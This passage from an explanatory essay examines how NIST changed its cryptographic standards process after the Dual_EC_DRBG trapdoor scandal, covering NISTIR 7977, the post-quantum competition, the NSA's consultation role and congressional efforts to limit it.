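So the rules would probably have brought the problem into the open by early 2006. But publicity would not have been enough to get the algorithm withdrawn, since NIST kept it for six years after the attack became public in August 2007. NISTIR 7977 would not have forced NIST to decide differently. The duty to answer comments applies only to drafts, although Lange had asked for a comment period that never ends. For published standards, NIST promises to work with cryptographers on "serious problems", but in 2007 it could have said that an unproven trapdoor was not a serious problem.

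Most importantly, no rule bars an algorithm merely because somebody could have hidden a trapdoor in it. NIST's staff told the visitors in 2014 that they should have asked whether this was possible, but the rules that followed don't include that question. Security proofs are also "not a prerequisite". A group of twelve civil society organisations and companies had asked NIST to provide one with every draft standard, but this would have excluded some sound algorithms, since even the Advanced Encryption Standard has no proof of the usual kind. A ban on unexplained constants would have excluded far fewer sound algorithms.

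### What became of the other promises?

In its February 2015 reply to the VCAT, NIST said it was "instituting an appeals mechanism". People could have appealed if they thought NIST had broken its own procedure, but not if they objected to the content of a standard. Schrotter and the IEEE Standards Association, which writes voluntary engineering standards, had both recommended an appeals process.

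NISTIR 7977 contains no appeals mechanism. The second draft, published only weeks before the reply, didn't have one either, so the public never had a proposal to comment on, and nobody raised the issue in the published second-round responses. NIST didn't explain the omission in the final text or the press release. It may have intended to set up appeals separately, or it may have dropped the idea. Under the current rules, someone who thinks NIST skipped a step can only complain to NIST itself. Even a narrow right of appeal would have been useful for Dual_EC_DRBG. An appeal couldn't have challenged the NSA's constants directly, but it could have made NIST publish where they came from.

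NIST made a more concrete promise in the same reply, and after Congress passed the 2015 budget it directed an additional $6 million to its cryptographic work, to pay for its own experts and outside research. It had begun recruiting on a small scale before that money arrived. *NIST Cryptographic Standards Program* (Romine, 2014) listed one new employee, one guest researcher and one faculty appointment from Georgetown University in October 2014, about three months after the VCAT had asked for more expertise. NIST set no staffing target, although Rivest had wanted a team of about 40, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the money made NIST as independent of the NSA's expertise as the reviewers intended.

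In February 2014, NIST also promised to examine how it had developed each of its existing cryptographic standards and to fix any that fell short of the new principles. By October, according to Romine, it had begun an internal review of older material. NIST also proposed withdrawing six old FIPS, and withdrew them in October 2015. One was the Escrowed Encryption Standard of 1994, the basis of the Clipper chip, which let the government recover users' keys. Companies had long since abandoned it, so withdrawing it was mostly a formality.

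A list of project news that NIST last updated in August 2025 has no entry on the outcome of the wider check. Instead, NIST reviews its older publications one at a time, asking for comments and then deciding whether to keep, revise or withdraw each one. Corsec (2025), a company that helps vendors get certified, noted an update to the SHA-3 standard, FIPS 202, in its March 2025 newsletter. These reviews are worthwhile, but they mainly cover whether an algorithm is still secure and useful, not whether NIST developed it properly, which NIST promised in 2014 to find out.

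NISTIR 7977 was due for review every five years, so the first review should have come by March 2021. The newest entry on the August 2025 list is the document's release in March 2016. In April 2026, by which time a second review was due, NIST's project page still presented the 2016 text and included the promise to review it. NIST therefore seems to have missed both deadlines. This failure is small compared with Dual_EC_DRBG, but odd, because NIST could have kept the rules up to date without anyone else's cooperation.

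### The post-quantum competition

The largest test of the new process has been NIST's search for algorithms that can withstand quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could break RSA and every elliptic-curve system, including the NSA's curves. NIST asked the public to comment on the requirements before it issued its call for replacements in December 2016, nine months after finishing NISTIR 7977.

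NIST received 82 submissions and accepted 69 as complete. It cut these to 26 in January 2019 and to 15 in July 2020, seven of them finalists and eight alternates. In July 2022 it chose Kyber for agreeing on encryption keys, and Dilithium, Falcon and SPHINCS+ for signatures. It kept four others for a fourth round of study. NIST published its reasons after each round.

Outside researchers broke many of the candidates during the evaluation, including some that had advanced far. In February 2022, Ward Beullens of IBM showed how to recover a secret key for the smallest version of Rainbow, one of three signature finalists, in about a weekend on a laptop. That July, weeks after NIST had advanced a key-agreement scheme called SIKE to the fourth round, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven broke its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. Both attacks came out before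 NIST had approved either scheme, and neither scheme became a standard, though the attacks could be taken as evidence that NIST came close to standardizing broken algorithms. In contrast, NIST already had two papers critical of Dual_EC_DRBG before it published that algorithm, and it went ahead.

NIST published drafts of the first three standards on 24 August 2023 and took comments until 22 November, the 90 days its rules require. It published the final versions on 13 August 2024 as FIPS 203 (based on Kyber), FIPS 204 (Dilithium) and FIPS 205 (SPHINCS+). In March 2025 NIST chose a fifth algorithm, HQC, as a backup for Kyber that relies on different mathematics.

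FIPS 203 also avoids the particular weakness of Dual_EC_DRBG. Its algorithm needs a large table of random-looking public numbers, which each user's software generates from a new random seed whenever it makes a key pair. A designer who chose one table for everybody might have been able to build in a secret. Kyber's designers deserve the credit for avoiding a fixed table, since NISTIR 7977 would have allowed one with a description of its origin.

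The post-quantum competition went well on the whole, though Bernstein has disputed the NSA's part in it. But it tested NIST's process where that process was already strongest. NIST had run successful open competitions long before 2013, and Dual_EC_DRBG never went through one. It became a standard through a closed committee and a Special Publication. Most NIST cryptography still gets far less attention than the post-quantum candidates did, and NISTIR 7977 lets NIST decide when a competition is worth the time and money. A better test would be an obscure Special Publication with a 30-day comment period and few outside readers.

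### Did users keep trusting NIST?

Ferguson's prediction that much of the world would reject NIST's standards has mostly not come true. Kostyuk and Landau concluded in 2022 that NIST remained the only viable source of internationally trusted cryptographic standards. But the lack of a rival is weak evidence of trust, because vendors who want federal customers need NIST's certificates whatever they think of the agency, and a competing institution would be slow and expensive to build.

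Cryptographers' participation in the post-quantum competition is more persuasive evidence, because it was voluntary. Bernstein, Lange and Ruben Niederhagen, who wrote the history of Dual_EC_DRBG cited earlier and had good reason to stay away, all helped design SPHINCS+, which is now a NIST standard. They may have trusted the competition more than the agency, since other cryptographers could check the results.

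Some governments don't rely only on NIST's choices. Germany's information security agency, the BSI, also recommends FrodoKEM and Classic McEliece, two conservative designs that NIST did not select, probably more out of caution about newer mathematics than suspicion of NIST. South Korea held its own post-quantum competition, which is closer to the split into national standards that Ferguson warned about, although countries had reasons to want their own cryptography long before Dual_EC_DRBG.

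## Has the NSA's role in NIST standards changed?

The legal basis of the NSA's role is the same as before the scandal. The US Code's *Computer standards program*, the section that gives NIST the job of developing standards for civilian federal systems, requires it to consult six other agencies as it does so, including the NSA, the Department of Defense and the Department of Homeland Security. The consultation is meant to improve security without duplicating work, and to ensure that NIST's standards complement those the NSA sets for national security systems.

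NIST must consult the NSA but can reject its views, so the law did not require NIST to accept the agency's constants for Dual_EC_DRBG. The NSA can also give its views officially through the advisory board that reviews NIST's proposed security standards, because a neighbouring section of the US Code reserves at least one seat for the agency.

### The two agreements

The memorandum of understanding (MOU) that NIST and the NSA signed in March 1989 gave the NSA much more power than the Computer Security Act had. In 1984 President Reagan had put the NSA in charge of all government systems containing "sensitive but unclassified" information. Congress reversed this with the Act, which limited the NSA to technical assistance on civilian systems. The privacy group EPIC argues in *Computer Security Act of 1987* that the NSA used the MOU to take back some of that authority.

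The text of the MOU, which Schneier (1996) reprinted in *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, largely supports this. NIST promised to request the NSA's assistance on "all matters related to cryptographic algorithms and cryptographic techniques". A working group with three members from each agency had to review new security techniques before NIST disclosed them, to make sure they were consistent with national security. If the agencies could not settle an issue within 60 days, either could take it to the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce, and it could go from there to the president. Under the MOU, "No action shall be taken on such an issue until it is resolved."

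The secretaries and the president had no deadline, so the NSA could have held up a standard simply by continuing to disagree. Because the review came before publication, outsiders might never have heard of the dispute. Other clauses left NIST more freedom. It had to follow the NSA's technical guidelines only as far as they suited the protection of sensitive civilian data, a condition that GAO, Congress's auditor, noted in its testimony on the *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum* (1989). Either agency could end the agreement with six months' notice.

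The agencies replaced this MOU in 2010. In *It's not you, it's me*, Access Now, a digital rights group that commented on NIST's draft rules, quotes clauses from the new MOU that require NIST to draw on the NSA's expertise "to the greatest extent possible" and to consult it on all matters related to cryptographic algorithms. The 1989 text already had very similar clauses, although Access Now presents them as an expansion of the NSA's role. According to Access Now, the new MOU also extended the purpose of the joint working group, so the group presumably kept meeting. The article does not mention whether a dispute would still halt NIST's work under the new MOU, which matters more than either of the quoted clauses.

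NIST said it would replace the 2010 MOU too. In October 2014, it described a re-evaluation of the MOU as "in progress" and noted that it had posted the existing text (NIST, 2014). The following February, NIST told the VCAT that it would develop a revised version to match its new principles. NISTIR 7977 mentions only "an MOU between the two agencies", without a date, and a NIST page updated in August 2025 lists the MOU among the papers from the 2014 review, but no later one. The agencies probably never signed a revision. They could have signed one without publishing it, but that would be strange after NIST had made a point of posting the old one.

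### What Congress tried

Members of the House tried to weaken the link between NIST and the NSA by removing the NSA from the list of agencies NIST consults and by restricting how the two agencies could spend their money.

Alan Grayson, a Florida Democrat, made the first attempt in May 2014. His entire proposal, *Amendment Offered by Mr. Grayson of Florida* (US House of Representatives, 2014), was to delete the words "the National Security Agency," from the law. The House science committee added it by voice vote to the FIRST Act, a bill on research funding. The committee's leaders then turned the NIST part of that act into a separate bill, H.R. 5035, which kept Grayson's change as section 12.

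The House passed H.R. 5035 by voice vote on 22 July 2014. None of the four members whose remarks appear in the Congressional Record's *NIST Reauthorization Act of 2014* (2014) mentioned the NSA. The next day the Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee, as the Senate's copy of the act (US Congress, 2014) shows, and it died there, according to LegiScan's page on the *NIST Reauthorization Act of 2014* (2014). Grayson had also introduced the same change as a separate bill, *H.R. 5099* (US House of Representatives, 2014), on 14 July, the day the VCAT adopted its report. LegiScan's *US HB5099* (2014) records that it died in a House subcommittee.

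Removing the NSA's name from the list might not have changed much. The Department of Defense would have stayed on the list, as Inside Defense noted, and the NSA is part of that department. NIST would still have had to keep its standards complementary with the NSA's. The list isn't exclusive, so NIST could have consulted the NSA anyway. In a letter quoted in ProPublica's *House Committee Puts NSA on Notice Over Encryption Standards*, Grayson told colleagues that NIST was "in no way precluded from interacting with NSA" and described the amendment as a message to the agency.

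The spending limits targeted sabotage more directly. In late May 2014, Grayson filed an amendment, printed in the Congressional Record (2014), to keep NIST from putting "any weaknesses known to NIST" into encryption standards. This wording would have covered the statistical bias in Dual_EC_DRBG, which NIST knew about, but arguably not the trapdoor, since NIST's staff did not believe there was one.

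On 19 June, Grayson, Rush Holt and Zoe Lofgren instead proposed a limit on how defence money could be used, and the House adopted it by voice vote. The text, in the Congressional Record's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2015* (2014), barred using the money to "consult" in a way that contravened the law's aim of improving information security. The NSA could still have advised NIST as long as its advice made standards more secure, so Access Now was wrong to write that the limit would make the two agencies effectively independent.

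Such a limit would have been hard to enforce, because a harmful change can have a respectable official reason, as the 2007 revision of Dual_EC_DRBG did. To prove a violation, someone would have had to know what the NSA asked for and why. A spokesperson for Grayson also warned that the agency might have access to classified funds that the limit didn't cover, as ProPublica reported in *House adopts Amendment to Bar NSA From Meddling With Encryption Standards*.

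On 3 June 2015, Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, proposed a version for the spending bill that funds NIST. It barred NIST from consulting the NSA or the CIA "to alter cryptographic or computer standards, except to improve information security". John Culberson, who was managing the bill, said that both parties accepted the amendment, according to the Congressional Record's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2016* (2015). Massie still asked for a recorded vote, which the chair postponed. A week later, Grayson offered another amendment to the defence bill, with the same stated purpose as the one the House had adopted in 2014. The House rejected this one by voice vote (Chemical Facility Security News, 2015), so there is no record of who changed sides.

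None of these efforts changed the permanent law. A limit of this kind covers only the money in a single spending act, so Congress would have had to renew it every year. In December 2014 Congress passed the Federal Information Security Modernization Act, which updated some cross-references in NIST's section of the law but did not change the consultation duty. Congress amended the section again in 2017, 2021 and 2022, and the NSA is still on the list of agencies NIST must consult. NIST does not seem to have pressed for a change either. Its February 2015 reply to the VCAT offered only a new MOU.

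### Should NIST cut the tie?

Those who want NIST separated from the NSA argue that an agency whose job includes breaking encryption should not help write encryption standards. Access Now grants that NIST could hire more experts to check the NSA's advice, but thinks it is dangerous to assume they would catch every flaw.

Critics can also point to the NSA-designed signature algorithm DSA, which is older than Dual_EC_DRBG. Bernstein (2022), in *NSA's influence on cryptographic standards*, lists several problems with it. Its keys were too small, and an attacker who had broken one target could quickly break more. Implementers could easily make mistakes with this kind of signature, as Sony did with the elliptic-curve version in the PlayStation 3. A designer could also have hidden a trapdoor in DSA. People disputed this at the time, but researchers later showed it was feasible. These faults are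 good reasons to distrust the NSA's designs, though they don't show that the agency introduced any of them on purpose.

The main argument for keeping NIST's tie to the NSA is that the agency knows things other cryptographers don't. The best example is the Data Encryption Standard. According to the NSA's internal history, the agency worked with IBM to strengthen the algorithm's substitution tables, and around 1990 academics found that the tables resisted a powerful attack they had only just discovered for themselves. But in the same project the NSA pressed for a shorter key, which made the standard easier to break by trying every key. In the 1970s, probably only the NSA could afford to do that.

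The NSA also has a practical reason to want some of NIST's algorithms to be strong, because it approves them for protecting information up to Top Secret. If the two agencies stopped working together, the government could end up with incompatible standards. *NIST's future without the NSA* (Route Fifty, 2014) quotes a warning that this "would be worse for everybody", because agencies could no longer use ordinary commercial products.

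Separating NIST from the NSA would also have left open the route that Dual_EC_DRBG took, through X9. The NSA could still supply algorithms to any standards body, whether or not NIST had to consult it. It therefore seems more useful for NIST to disclose what the NSA contributes, whether directly or through another body, than to end the contact.

### What NIST now discloses

In May 2014, NIST admitted to the outside reviewers that some of the NSA's feedback on draft standards had never become public. It had also left out some contributors' names because the NSA's pre-publication review took too long, according to the minutes that NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology published. NISTIR 7977 tightened the rules in three ways:

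- NIST must publicly acknowledge every contribution that significantly affects a standard.
- If another agency's employees designed an algorithm, NIST must name that agency as the designer, even where it cannot name the people. The law keeps some NSA employees' names secret.
- When a federal agency comments on a draft during the public comment period, NIST must publish and answer the comment as it would anyone else's.

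Under these rules, NIST would have had to identify Dual_EC_DRBG as an NSA design.

The rules are much looser about what the NSA says in private. Technical staff from the two agencies still meet every month to discuss current work and future priorities. NIST promises to "consider and acknowledge" comments from these meetings but does not promise to publish them, so a reader may learn that the NSA influenced a standard without finding out what it asked for. This falls short of the full public record that Rivest wanted. If someone requests the documents under the Freedom of Information Act, both agencies normally review them before release, and either may remove exempt material.

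NISTIR 7977 also acknowledges that NIST's mission may conflict with the law enforcement and national security missions of other agencies, and says that NIST makes the final decision on a standard. This is a clearer claim to independence than the 1989 MOU allowed. But NIST also had the final decision on Dual_EC_DRBG and still deferred to the NSA.

### The NSA's explanations

The NSA has never said publicly whether it knows the secret number behind Dual_EC_DRBG. On 30 September 2013, a few weeks after the first reports, it defended its work on standards in general terms, saying that it used the cryptography it recommended and did "not make recommendations that we cannot stand behind". Rodney Frelinghuysen, the Republican who chaired the House's defence spending panel, read the statement aloud during the June 2014 debate and called the idea of deliberate sabotage "ridiculous".

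This defence would work for most algorithms, but it fails for Dual_EC_DRBG. If only the NSA knows the secret number, it can use the generator in its own equipment without worrying that a foreign government will exploit the trapdoor. The NSA could therefore have been willing to use the algorithm whether or not it had planted a trapdoor.

Michael Wertheimer, then the NSA's director of research, went further in early 2015, writing in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* that the agency should have stopped supporting the algorithm as soon as researchers discovered that it could contain a trapdoor. He called the failure to do so "regrettable". The apology covers only what happened after outsiders had noticed the problem, and does not explain why the NSA had blocked the safer way of generating Q that Johnson mentioned in 2004.

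Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon tried to find out more after a related incident in 2015, when the network equipment company Juniper discovered unauthorised code in its firewalls, which used Dual_EC_DRBG. Intruders had replaced the constant Q with one of their own so that they could use the trapdoor themselves. Reuters reported in October 2020 that the NSA had told Wyden's staff in 2018 about a "lessons learned" report on this and other incidents, but later said it could not find the document. If the agency did lose the report, it is unlikely to have used it to guide its later work on standards.

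### The post-quantum dispute

The post-quantum competition revived the argument. The NSA entered no designs of its own, but its mathematicians helped NIST by trying to break other people's. Rob Joyce, the agency's director of cybersecurity, told Bloomberg in May 2022 that there were "no backdoors" in the new standards.

Bernstein was not satisfied with such assurances. In March 2022 he asked NIST for its records on the NSA's part in the project, and that August he sued in federal court in Washington, saying NIST had produced none. NIST has since released documents, and Bernstein argues that they show the NSA was more involved than NIST had let the public believe.

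In October 2023 Bernstein also accused NIST of overstating the security of Kyber-512, the smallest version of its chosen key-agreement scheme. He said NIST had multiplied two parts of its estimate of the work an attack requires, when it should have added them. Moody replied in *New Scientist* that NIST respected Bernstein's opinion but disagreed with the analysis. Bernstein helped design NTRU Prime, a rival scheme that NIST did not select, so he had a stake in the outcome, but that doesn't affect whether the arithmetic is right.

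The NSA requires the largest version of Kyber for national security systems. This is weak evidence about whether it distrusts the smaller versions, because it has long demanded extra security margin for classified data. The case against Kyber is much weaker than the one against Dual_EC_DRBG. Academic and industry cryptographers designed Kyber in the open, and it has no unexplained constants. Bernstein's complaint about the records is stronger, because he had to sue for information about the NSA's role in a project that NIST had presented as a model of openness. NIST could avoid much of this suspicion by publishing summaries of its monthly meetings with the NSA, without names or classified details.
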